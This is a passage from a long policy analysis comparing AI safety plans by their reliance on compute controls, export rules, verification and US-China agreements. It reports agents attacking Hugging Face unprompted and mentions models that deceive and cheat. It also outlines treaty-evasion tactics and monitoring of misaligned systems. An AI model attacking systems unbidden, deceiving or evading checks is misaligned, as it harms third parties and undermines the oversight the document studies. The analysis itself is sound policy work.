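Putting the chips in one place also gives an enemy a single place to attack. Spreading them over several campuses would reduce that risk, but the intelligence specialists Harris and Harris consulted considered the cables between campuses too easy to tap. Hausenloy and colleagues mention a network of fewer than ten laboratories as an alternative to a single laboratory, but acknowledge that it would be harder to secure.

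Harris and Harris don't think anyone can build an impenetrable site. They propose making attacks expensive and easy to trace, so that the United States could credibly threaten to retaliate. Aschenbrenner would even use nuclear deterrence to protect the data centers. Such threats are more believable as a response to a missile strike than to an unexplained fire or a batch of faulty transformers.

An attack on the secure site could also make the project's model easier to steal. If an attack destroyed the site during a race, the project would have to stop or move to a less secure data center. Harris and Harris note that if neither side were racing, the project could avoid this problem by keeping its model in safe storage while it repaired the building. MAGIC could accept such a delay if its cap held, but an American project with a six-month lead could lose all of that lead during the repairs.

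## Plans in which compute is a supporting measure

Supporters of a national project gather chips because they expect the side with the most compute to decide how superintelligence arrives. Most AI developers and many alignment researchers expect safety to come mainly from technical work on the AI systems. Their plans usually mention chips as a way to gain time for that work or to decide which models need testing.

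### Where the safety is supposed to come from

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two lines of defense against AI systems with the wrong goals. Developers try to train the system well, with other AI systems helping people judge its work. They also monitor it and restrict what it can reach, so that it can't do serious damage if the training fails. The plan assumes that abilities grow fairly smoothly as developers add compute and research effort. If so, developers will meet each problem in a weaker system before a stronger one makes it dangerous. The plan uses compute to help predict future abilities and doesn't require anyone to ration it.

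Sam Bowman, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, wrote *The Checklist* (2024) about what a company like his would have to get right. In his plan, the company stays near the frontier and learns to keep the first very capable AI systems harmless, even if it can't fully trust them. It then has those systems do most of the research needed to align their successors. Bowman leaves the list for the final stage empty because he hopes governments and other institutions will be making the big decisions by then.

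Joshua Clymer's *Planning for extreme AI risks* sets out a similar plan for an imaginary developer, Magma. Magma scales up aggressively until AI greatly speeds up its research, then shifts most of its resources to safety. It hopes to build AI systems that people can trust to take over the safety research. If that looks impossible, Magma can push for a long, coordinated pause. Such a pause would need many of the controls that Scher and colleagues describe, so the plan depends on compute controls if alignment proves hard.

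Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries more about the speed of AI progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that AI has begun to build its own successors and could advance faster than people's ability to control it. He also cites an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to. He thinks an extra year or two of alignment work before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

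Amodei proposes three steps, none of which is a halt to training. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, developers in democratic countries would agree on limits to the pace of progress, and governments would then seek coordination with authoritarian states.

### Compute size as a trigger for testing

Governments can use compute to identify which models need attention without forbidding any of them. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI's leaders proposed an international agency like the IAEA to inspect and audit any project above some threshold of capability or of resources such as compute. They thought tracking compute and energy use would help make this workable. They gave no figure for the threshold, and OpenAI didn't wait for such an agency before training larger models.

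Anthropic published a more specific version in June 2026, aimed mainly at the US government. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the rules would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either have over $500 million in AI revenue or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would publish a safety framework, report on risks at least every six months and hire an independent evaluator. A government agency could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

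Anthropic's framework uses the same threshold as ControlAI's training license, 10^25 FLOP, but the threshold matters less in Anthropic's framework. At MIRI's estimated price per operation, a training run of that size costs about $10 million, which many companies can afford, so the financial conditions mostly determine which companies are covered. The rules would not cover a small company that trained a dangerous model cheaply.

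Anthropic would review the criteria at least once a year and eventually replace the compute threshold with measures of capability, because it expects dangerous models to need less compute over time.

### Export controls and the American lead

Anthropic has long asked for tighter export controls. In March 2025, it asked for both tighter controls and 50 gigawatts of additional American power by 2027, enough for about 45 data centers the size of New Carlisle (Jones 2025). Three months later, in testimony to Congress, co-founder Jack Clark asked for stronger controls on computing resources and for export restrictions on the parameters of certain models (Clark 2025).

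The list has since grown. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) quotes Amodei asking Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment. He also wants a crackdown on smuggling and on China's remote use of data centers in other countries. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi) lists the three bills he backed in November as MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. As introduced in 2025, the Chip Security bill would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location.

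Amodei seems to need these controls for only a few years, while MIRI's agreement might have to hold for decades. In a January 2026 essay quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), he wrote that China was several years behind in producing frontier chips in quantity. He expected the critical period for building very powerful AI to fall within those years.

Whether Amodei's plan could work without export controls depends on how far ahead the United States is. The Institute for Progress estimates from past trends that Chinese and open-weight models lag the frontier by around eight months. If American developers gave up one year of progress, the least that Amodei hopes for, while China kept its pace, China would end up four months ahead. Amodei says authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, so he needs either controls that slow China or an agreement under which China slows itself. On these numbers,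 export controls are close to central to his safety argument, although he presents them as one item in a longer list.

The calculation may be too pessimistic, because a follower sometimes slows down when the leader does. American companies and security agencies accuse Chinese developers of distilling American models, and a slower American frontier would give those developers less to copy. thezvi also doubts that China would push the frontier far by itself.

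Anthropic hasn't waited for the controls either, and has begun working with embedded evaluators. It also moved the pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). The plan would therefore go ahead without export controls, but without them it would probably gain months at most, while Amodei's argument calls for a year or two.

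Even with the controls, the lead may be smaller than he hopes. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that Chinese companies rent the best American chips in Southeast Asian data centers, and that President Trump has been open to selling China the H200, one of Nvidia's strong older chips.

### Chips for safety research, and security for the models

Developers can also give safety research more of their own compute. This requires no treaty or inspectors, but outsiders can't easily check it. In July 2023, OpenAI promised to use a fifth of the compute it had secured by then for research on aligning superintelligence. It dissolved the team leading that research less than a year later.

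Such promises matter most in the plans that rely on AI to do the alignment research, because the AIs doing it need chips to run on. The company in Bowman's plan and Clymer's Magma could do without export controls if they had a large enough lead, but both would still need to set aside some of their own compute for this research. Each company decides that share in its own budget, and no outside authority enforces it.

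The Institute for Progress proposes two partial remedies. Companies would publish how they divide their compute among training, other research and serving customers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing center, could subsidize compute for alignment teams through direct contracts with the companies. But the Institute doesn't want to make the disclosure compulsory, so a company that was cutting its safety research could decline to publish.

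All these authors want better protection for model parameters, because the theft of a frontier model would eliminate the lead that its developer hoped to use for safety work. Bowman expects developers to need defenses against attacks that the most capable states treat as a top priority. Anthropic cited protecting its parameters as one reason for its six-week delay. The Institute for Progress proposes that government agencies and research centers agree on guidelines and test them in a government facility.

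### Paying now for an agreement later

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI development. The Institute for Progress responded in August with *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues. They say they aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks, so they looked for measures that would have little downside, or still do some good, if automated AI research turned out to be harmless.

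The Institute's version of pacing would change what companies do with their chips without changing how many there are. Experts would set thresholds in advance for dangerous kinds of automated research. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move compute and staff to serving customers or to safety work. Kokotajlo's proposal to reserve 80 percent of compute for customers would have a similar effect, but the Institute's version would start only once the danger was visible.

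A government that wants to restrict only the dangerous research has to distinguish it from a data center's other work. The Institute for Progress argues that without better verification technology, an international agreement would probably require large-scale inspections or shutting down data centers, and that pacing could turn into a pause.

By some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on technical AI verification. Hardware is also an obstacle, since one advanced server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and a full rack over $3 million. The Institute's proposed verification consortium would lend researchers a test cluster, which might cost tens of millions of dollars.

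The consortium would also run a contest in which each team does real AI work on a small cluster (under a megawatt) under a mock agreement with the others. Teams could win prizes for breaking the agreement without getting caught, or for proving that another team had broken it. The contest would give the equipment far more hostile testing than the two existing pilots can. The consortium would then help build a complete data center that outsiders can verify, and intelligence officers would look for ways to evade the checks.

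Marsh proposes a similar preparation, a package that would convert data centers so that they can run approved models but not train new ones. A few thousand trained installers and auditors would be ready to install it. He expects AI companies to fight any agreement that requires unplugging chips, because running models is their main source of revenue.

If Congress funded none of the verification work, most of the Institute's other proposals would still make sense. Better defenses against cyberattacks and a testing center with a budget of at least $84 million a year would be useful either way. Compute verification is a supporting measure here because the Institute postpones the decision about slowing AI down. If the United States and China later agreed to hold back the most dangerous research, verification would become central because the agreement would depend on it.

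There may not be enough time for this. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that AI could fully automate AI research by 2028. A simple model by METR, an organization that measures AI abilities, projects that 99 percent of the tasks will be automated in 2032. Verification equipment would take one to two years even by optimistic estimates, so the 2028 date leaves almost no time to set up a consortium first. The Institute's fallback is for American intelligence agencies to track foreign chips and their use from outside, which would give some assurance to Washington but not to China.

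| Plan | Compute measures | If nobody adopts them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2023) | International tracking, inspection above a threshold | OpenAI kept building |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | Growth in compute as a prompt for tests | The argument holds if progress is smooth |
| *The Checklist* | Security against states, chips for AI safety researchers | Thieves could erase the lead, or research could stall |
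| Clymer's Magma | Chips for safety research, a verified pause as backup | The plan works only if alignment is quick |
| Anthropic and Amodei (2025–2026) | Export controls, more power, security, a 10^25 FLOP trigger | The plan goes ahead with much less time |
| Institute for Progress (2026) | Verification research, export controls, tracking of chip sales, security, more power | Governments can't check a later agreement well |

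### Why these authors give compute a smaller role

A company can decide what it trains but can't control anyone else's chips. At Davos in January 2026, Amodei said American companies couldn't slow down because adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said a slowdown "would require some coordination", according to the Observer's *Dario Amodei Challenges Jensen Huang's Vision of Global A.I. Integration* (2026). Even coordination among American companies is legally difficult without government help. Since laws take time, Amodei wants companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

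This explains why a developer's internal plan contains no worldwide compute cap, but not what developers ask of governments, which have power over other people's chips. The laws Anthropic wants would restrict hardware in China, but in the United States they would restrict models according to their risks and abilities.

These plans treat compute as a supporting measure partly because it is a weak measure of danger. Anthropic intends to replace its own compute threshold for the same reason. Capability tests come closer to measuring what regulators care about, but MIRI objects that they happen only after training has begun. The developers' position is reasonable if a dangerous model can still be contained when it reaches testing.

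Technical work is also necessary under almost every plan. MIRI's halt ends only when alignment research has succeeded. Amodei thinks this research has become much more productive because today's models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can study those failures directly. He says slowing down in 2023 would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. That is a good argument for doing the research now, but it doesn't show how long it will take.

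These plans also give more weight to what would be lost in a long halt. The Institute for Progress mentions economic growth and cures for diseases. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI couldn't be built safely. thezvi replies that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks Anthropic can build it safely, or how the company would find out if it couldn't. He also asks Amodei whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant country joined. The answer would show how much of Amodei's objection is about China and how much is about the pause itself.

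### Whether the plans leave enough time

Amodei's November proposals show how hard it is to gain a year through rules for companies alone. He suggests that developers wait 60 to 90 days before they use a more capable model to improve future ones. Even if each wait delayed the next generation of models by the full 60 to 90 days, developers would need four to six generations to gain one year. The real delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep working with the older model.

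Another of his rules could gain more time by letting the government block a developer from training or running a model whose abilities had passed certain limits, unless safeguards had improved to match. Strictly applied, this could delay American companies as long as a compute cap would, and officials wouldn't need to count chips. It wouldn't slow a foreign project, so the length of the delay would again depend on the American lead or on an agreement with China.

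The rules also need someone to enforce them. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, responds that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. Amodei wants the government to have the power to block models, which would partly answer this objection if Congress granted it. For now, the evaluators depend on the companies' consent, and thezvi reports that the companies, which have intellectual property to protect, aren't giving evaluators the full access that an employee has.

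Critics worry more generally about plans that depend on developers behaving well. Marsh thinks it extremely likely that, without government oversight, at least one company would rush toward a misaligned superintelligence. A careful company's alignment research would then help only if the careless company used it.

Amodei's answer is a "race to the top". He thinks companies copy good safety practices because they compete for employees and customers. OpenAI promised to admit evaluators soon after Anthropic did, which is some evidence for this. But a company can admit evaluators without falling behind, and it could lose the market if it gave up a year of progress. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, thezvi complains that Amodei in effect commits Anthropic to racing on the grounds that others will go ahead regardless.

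Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further. They have proposed a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. An American ban would deal with the careless American company, but stopping the foreign project would still depend on the same export controls and negotiations that Amodei relies on. If those failed, the United States would have no frontier program of its own.

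Using compute controls as a supporting measure is defensible if alignment takes months, or perhaps a year or two with help from AI, and if people get clear warnings first. Google DeepMind's assumption of smooth progress matters because sudden jumps would remove the warnings. If alignment takes ten years, as Kokotajlo thinks it might without AI's help, none of these plans gains enough time unless governments impose limits.

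### Commercial and campaigning interests

Anthropic has a lot of money at stake in this debate. Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that some readers of Amodei's September essay called it marketing before the company's stock market listing, while others called it far too little. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow and had just had two profitable quarters in a row. A slower race could help whoever is in front. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out in China's state press that chip controls also hold back Chinese developers, whose open models compete with Anthropic's.

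Karpf concludes that nobody should rely on the industry to restrain itself, and Amodei agrees that self-regulation isn't enough. The opponents of chip controls have interests too. Nvidia's chief executive lobbied for looser export rules, and his company earns money on the chips that the controls would block.

Advocates of much stricter limits have their own reasons to call moderate plans inadequate. ControlAI is a campaign group, MIRI's leaders have a book to promote, and Casar is seeking support for a bill. These motives don't make their estimates of the available time wrong, but the estimates deserve as much scrutiny as Anthropic's.

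Of the measures Amodei advocates, export controls probably burden his company, Anthropic, very little, whereas a waiting period slows its research. Anthropic plans to try a wait of 14 days, much shorter than the 60 to 90 days he suggests for a law. He could fairly answer that a company waiting alone loses ground to its rivals, which is why he wants a law that binds them all.

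## Securing China's participation

Limits on American AI companies gain little time if Chinese companies keep advancing. Amodei would hold China back with export controls while governments look for an agreement, but most plans that depend on compute controls need China to accept limits and inspectors at home. Whether it would accept them depends on what its leaders want and what they would get in return.

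### What the plans assume about China

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues begins with the United States and China already jointly leading the coalition. A government would agree to this only if it had concluded that superintelligence would be a disaster even for the country that built it, since a government that still hoped to win would have no reason to stop. Beijing would have to change its mind drastically, but no more than Washington would, whichever country was ahead.

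The AI Futures Project expects China to join Plan A for two reasons, according to Alexander in Astral Codex Ten. Chinese leaders would share American worries that AI is moving too fast, disrupting society and possibly threatening human survival. They would also know that China was losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve their position.

A tie in AI capabilities would mean little if one economy grew much faster. In Alexander's example, AI helps the American economy grow by 150 percent a year and the Chinese economy by 100 percent. After ten years, the American economy has grown by a factor of (2.5 ÷ 2)^10, or about 9, relative to China's, and the United States could easily crush China. Plan A would therefore confine AI-assisted growth to special economic zones that all the parties monitor. This would give China some protection against falling behind later, but foreign inspectors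 would monitor its factories as well as its data centers.

*A Narrow Path* requires a global treaty that China would keep for 20 years. Under Aguirre's plan, the United States pauses first and may resume if others don't follow. This assumes that Chinese leaders would believe the warning that the United States may resume, and would prefer a joint pause to a renewed race.

National-project plans treat China as an opponent. Aschenbrenner would wait until the United States had pulled ahead before offering benefits to countries that accept limits, so China would be negotiating from a weaker position. Some evidence suggests that a lead makes the leader more willing to talk, though that doesn't mean China would accept American terms. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that President Trump has more room to approve talks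 because he is confident that America is ahead.

| Plan | What it needs from China | Why China might go along |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Joint leadership from the start | Fear of superintelligence |
| Plan A | Mutual audits and a shared ceiling | The same fear, and a tie instead of a loss |
| *A Narrow Path* | National laws, then a treaty | Fear of AI that nobody can control |
| *Keep the Future Human* | A matching pause | The United States would otherwise resume |
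| MAGIC | A ban on large training runs at home | A share in the results, and no chips for countries that refuse |
| Aschenbrenner's national project | Nothing at first, limits later | Benefits from a stronger rival |

### Why a shared fear may not produce a deal

Friedman thinks Plan A overlooks the difference between knowing how to monitor a data center and getting a government's permission to enter it. Two governments can both fear uncontrolled AI and still disagree about who keeps the technological lead, who sees frontier research, who sets the limits and who inspects sites with military links.

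Plan A would give China access to algorithms and time for its companies to catch up. Friedman argues that these terms would attract Beijing but are the ones Washington is most likely to reject. A deal that preserved a decisive American lead would appeal more to Washington, but Chinese leaders would see it as a way to contain China. Better inspection equipment can't resolve this disagreement if no division of the benefits is acceptable to both sides.

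Friedman also disputes what he describes as Plan A's claim that the Chinese Communist Party doesn't yet appreciate how important superintelligence is and will change its position once the stakes are evident. He argues that Chinese leaders might understand the danger perfectly well and still prefer less capable AI that they control themselves. The Party considers technological self-reliance essential to its own security, economic growth and a modern military, and an agreement that exposed Chinese research could threaten all of these.

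The prospect of an enforced tie partly answers Friedman. A government that expects to lose a race may accept terms it would otherwise refuse, even if it cares about self-reliance. But this argument works only while China expects to lose. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

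The argument also makes the deal harder to sell in Washington. If China gains from a tie, the United States gives up a lead, which it would do only if it feared the race more than it valued winning. Trump doesn't appear to fear it that much. He told reporters in November 2026 that "Whoever wins SI wins", using his abbreviation for "super intelligence" (Global Times, *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties*, 2026). He has also resisted calls to slow AI development because he thinks a slowdown would help China catch up (Sedensky, *Bessent*, 2026).

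In the AI Futures Project's Plan A, several frightening incidents change the American government's mind. The first real incidents haven't had that effect. Four months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Trump was still promising to oppose "any form of globalist regulation" (quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). A worse incident might change his view, but the plan depends on one that alarms the American and Chinese governments at about the same time.

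Even a willing American president couldn't carry out Plan A alone. Friedman points out that private companies own the country's data centers, Congress controls spending, courts protect property and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent. China's government can direct companies and build infrastructure quickly, but it is poorly suited to independent audits and to honest disclosure of military work. Friedman thinks Plan A gives each country tasks that the other is better suited to.

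### Most inspections would take place in American data centers

Under mutual inspection, the same rules would apply to both countries, but inspectors would mostly check American chips. Five American companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, about seven times China's share of roughly a tenth. To rule out a hidden training run of a given size, inspectors would therefore need about seven times as many random checks of these companies' chips as of China's.

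Inspections would appeal to China because its inspectors would see much of the American AI industry. American companies would bear most of the cost and expose most of the secrets. Monitoring equipment that reports only brief findings on compliance would reduce this imbalance, so American companies have more to gain from good equipment than Chinese companies do.

Searching for undeclared chips would burden China more than the United States. To find smuggled chips, American inspectors would want broad rights to search Chinese sites and question Chinese dealers. The two governments could trade these rights for Chinese access to American data centers, although each would be giving its rival access that it normally guards closely.

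China might also object to a deal that left the United States with most of the chips. Scher and colleagues propose the same training cap for everyone, but the United States, with seven times as much hardware, could run many more copies of existing models. China already makes a similar objection in nuclear arms control. An article in Global Times, a state newspaper, called three-way nuclear negotiations with the United States and Russia neither fair nor realistic at this stage because China's arsenal is so much smaller. Negotiators might have to limit each country's total chips, or let China build more before the limits applied.

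The location of data centers would also be hard to agree on. Friedman reports that Plan A would put Chinese data centers in Canada and American ones in Mongolia, where the rival country could more easily reach them if the deal collapsed. He thinks this would encourage each country to seize or destroy the other's data centers during a false alarm, and he notes that Canada and Mongolia would have their own views on hosting them. The plan would also require the United States to change its policy, since Trump said in November that he wouldn't let American companies build data centers overseas.

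### Chip access as payment

The United States could offer China chips, which China has long sought. But the value of this offer depends on how well China can make its own. A country that relies on foreign chips loses much more than a self-sufficient one if it breaks an agreement and its suppliers cut it off.

The evidence from November 2026 is mixed. Chinese customers have ordered few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chip that China may buy under license. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side in talks with China, attributes the low demand to China's efforts to build its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He thinks China is probably many years behind.

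China may still want American chips even though it has ordered few H200s, because the H200 is a second-tier product and Chinese companies also rent better chips abroad. On November 16, the US Commerce Department moved to restrict this remote access too, under an interim rule that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, says in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* that stopping the spiral of new export controls is very important for China.

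Relief from export controls would probably be valuable to China. The United States could make this relief conditional by delivering chips only to monitored sites and stopping deliveries if China cheated. China would keep the chips it had already received, but inspectors would know where they were. Offering chip-making equipment would be riskier, because it would permanently reduce China's dependence on foreign suppliers. The draft by Scher and colleagues would let the United States veto such sales.

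Some plans need this leverage to last longer than others do. If China is many years behind in chipmaking, access to chips could help sustain Plan A for much of its planned decade, but it is a poor basis for an agreement that may have to last several decades. Even Trump has acknowledged that China will develop its own chips if the United States refuses to supply them.

Other offers, such as access to Plan A's models or MAGIC's scientific tools, would keep their value longer. Governments could also promise to share the profits if anyone built a safe and highly profitable general AI, so that staying in the agreement would pay better than trying to win alone. But a country would have to trust the winner to keep this promise when nobody was strong enough to enforce it.

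### Taiwan and the other chip-making countries

Plan A needs auditors in every advanced chip factory. Alexander, writing in Astral Codex Ten, expects no difficulty with this because the factories are in the United States, China or "client states kept on very short leashes".

This underestimates Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, whose companies supply essential parts and machines. Friedman expects these governments to bargain over access to technology, security guarantees, exemptions and a share of the profits. The United States has previously persuaded some of them to restrict sales to China, but it would now also be asking them to admit Chinese auditors.

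Taiwan has the most to fear, because auditors working for a government that claims the island would be inside the industry that makes Taiwan valuable to its allies. China would probably refuse to sign anything that treated Taiwan as a state. The nuclear model suggested by Scher and colleagues deals with China's objection, since Taiwan wouldn't have to join the agreement. It could also ease Taiwan's fears if the auditors worked for an international agency and both governments received only the auditors' chip counts.

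That model leaves open what would happen in a crisis over Taiwan. A Chinese blockade could stop chip deliveries and keep inspectors out of the factories. The United States would then have to decide whether to keep an AI agreement with a country it might soon be fighting.

### Enforcing a treaty inside China

If Beijing signed an agreement, Chinese officials and companies would still have to carry it out. A sympathetic critic red-teamed *A Narrow Path* by looking for ways that the incentives these officials and companies face could make the plan fail.

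ControlAI wants national regulators that are independent of politicians and can stop training runs, revoke licenses and dissolve companies. Chinese regulators rarely have that independence, and they enforce AI rules in campaigns that follow the Party's current priorities. A regulator under pressure from a ministry or a favored company might repeatedly overlook underreported training runs until a laboratory had made substantial progress toward superintelligence.

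The critic recommends relying on competence and outside checks instead of independence. China's civil nuclear industry is a precedent. IAEA inspectors work there alongside Chinese agencies within Party-led ministries, and by most accounts the system works.

Local governments could be a bigger obstacle. During a national campaign against air pollution from 2013 to 2017, officials in Hebei and Shandong underreported emissions and disabled monitors to protect local industry. They stopped only when the central government sent its own inspection teams. Local officials might protect an AI company or data center in the same way for the investment and prestige it brings.

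A company could evade a compute threshold by training several models below it, some of them on unregistered chips, and then merging them into a much more capable one. Its internal review board probably wouldn't prevent this. Internal oversight at the Chinese retailer Pinduoduo was too weak to stop it from releasing apps that exploited Android vulnerabilities to collect users' data. The Party committees inside Chinese companies might do better, but only if the Party wanted the rules enforced.

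The critic's last concern is that China may leave the treaty once it no longer needs foreign chips. *A Narrow Path* addresses withdrawal in Phase 1, after the treaty system is in place. The critic wants penalties and rewards from the beginning. The rewards would include access to advanced chips with built-in controls and to the best safety-tested models.

These problems are most serious for a licensing system like ControlAI's, in which a Chinese regulator decides what to approve. Scher and colleagues and the AI Futures Project would put foreign inspectors, who wouldn't answer to a provincial governor, in the data centers. But they can't search every province for small clusters, so enforcing a limit of 16 H100-equivalents would still depend on local police and officials. These problems affect Plan A less because it can tolerate a few thousand small owners.

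The exercise doesn't show that an agreement with China is impossible, and the critic rejects that conclusion. The critic thinks the United States and its leading AI companies may currently be a greater obstacle than China. American enforcement is also vulnerable because companies could challenge inspections in court and a new president could abandon the policy.

### What the two governments have agreed so far

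American and Chinese officials discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, and the current series of talks began in September 2026. Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that could affect national security. At a summit in Washington later that week, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November.

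Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should never launch a major military operation by itself. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included this. The agreement he described contains no way to check a military system.

The formal dialogue was to follow separately. The two governments confirmed November 27 as the date, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a news report from Taiwan's UDN. It is unclear whether officials met that day.

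Compute doesn't appear to have been on the agenda. Yuyuan Tantian, an account run by China's state broadcaster, listed three subjects in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*: a shared way of grading AI risks, rules for reporting incidents, and a larger role for China and other countries in AI governance. According to ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026), Bessent expected to discuss how to test advanced models before release and how to keep humans in charge, and hoped to set up the warning channel. Neither list included training caps, chip registers or data center inspections.

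The topics could still help prepare for compute controls. The Chinese account calls for rules on which incidents governments must report, how quickly, and what happens if they don't. Paul Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need domestic laws requiring AI companies to report serious incidents to their own governments. Such laws would give officials some practice at getting information from companies. The work on grading risks could also help with a shared ceiling like Plan A's, since the two countries would need the same definition of a dangerous model.

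Public statements show less interest in holding AI back. At a dinner in New York on November 11, China's ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke of a stable relationship based on respect, fairness and equal treatment. Those terms fit an enforced tie better than a permanent American lead, but he was describing the whole relationship, not limits on AI. Cui Fan, a professor at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, told Global Times that Washington seems to want the two countries to manage risks together while it keeps its technological advantage. Friedman warned that China would see that kind of deal as containment.

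Outside experts expect little more for now. McGuire thinks the results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship can support. Chan thinks a grand bargain or an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

Friedman instead suggests a series of smaller steps: notifying each other of incidents, testing jointly for specific catastrophic abilities, keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons, opening declared civilian data centers to limited inspection, and easing export controls under certain conditions. The talks have touched on the first three in some form but not on the last two, which involve compute. The United States tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

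## Keeping the controls effective as algorithms and chips improve

An agreement with China might have to hold for a decade or more, while researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. A limit that prevents anyone from building a dangerous system in the first year might not do so in the fifth. Cheaper chips would also let more people afford a training run of any given size.

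### How quickly a fixed limit erodes

Suppose it takes C FLOP to train a dangerous system today, and better algorithms divide that number by g every year. After t years, the same system takes C / g^t. A developer can train it within a legal limit of T FLOP once C / g^t has fallen to T, which takes

t = ln(C/T) / ln(g) years

Nobody knows C, so the table uses 10^27 FLOP, the cap that Aguirre proposes, as an example. MIRI's cap of 10^24 is a thousand times lower, and ln(1,000) is about 6.9. The table shows how long MIRI's cap would work at four rates of progress, and when the system would fit into a run of 10^22 FLOP, below which MIRI's draft requires no monitoring.

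| Fall in compute needed per year | Years until 10^24 FLOP is enough | Years until 10^22 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 6.3 | 10.5 |
| 6 times | 3.9 | 6.4 |
| 16 times | 2.5 | 4.2 |
| 60 times | 1.7 | 2.8 |

The calculation assumes that research continues unhindered at a steady rate. The rate matters more than the starting point. If the dangerous system takes 10^26 FLOP rather than the assumed amount, the cap fails 2.1 years sooner at the threefold rate and about half a year sooner at the sixtyfold rate.

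Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. If efficiency improves threefold a year, one such invention would shorten the time a cap stays effective by 1.8 years. They worry about jumps more than steady progress, because steady progress would give governments plenty of warning that the agreement was becoming unstable.

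Chip prices don't appear in the formula, but they affect who can reach the limit. Pilz, Heim and Brown's *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* combines the effects of cheaper hardware and better algorithms into a single measure, the cost of training a model to a given performance. If the price of a given amount of chip performance falls 30 percent a year, as Alexander estimates, and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, that cost falls by a factor of 4.3 a year. A system that costs $1 billion to train would cost $1 million in less than five years.

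Pilz and colleagues find that improvements in algorithms and chips let more people afford a given capability and also let the same money buy more capability than before. Without a cap on compute, the largest developers can use the second effect to stay ahead. A cap stops them from scaling up while small developers can still catch up, so the gap narrows.

### Where the rates come from

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates of algorithmic progress from threefold to sixtyfold a year. The threefold figure, which MIRI used when it set its cap, comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues that compared how well language models from different years predict text. Researchers using this method compare how much training compute models needed in each year to reach a chosen level of performance.

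*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) reaches a similar estimate using a different method. It measures ability by time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model can complete. Within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, it compares models trained with different amounts of compute. Models in one family share most of their methods, so the comparison shows how much compute alone helps. The paper then attributes to algorithms the improvement over the years that growth in compute doesn't explain, which gives an estimate of algorithmic progress of about 3.5-fold a year.

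The highest estimates measure how much less compute a later developer needs to match a score that someone else has already reached. Catching up should be easier than advancing the frontier, because the later developer knows the goal is achievable, can copy published methods, and can train on the stronger model's outputs. A small model may also match a large one on a test without matching it in general, which would make the measured rate too high.

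A rate of sixtyfold a year almost certainly can't last, because after five years a model would need less than a 700-millionth of the original compute. But a year or two at that rate would make MIRI's cap ineffective.

The lower rates probably apply until someone trains a dangerous system, and the higher ones afterwards, when others have a model to copy. This supports the view of Scher and colleagues that governments must act before anyone trains such a system. An agreement that began later would probably have much less time than the threefold figure implies.

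### How governments could lose the ability to restrain AI

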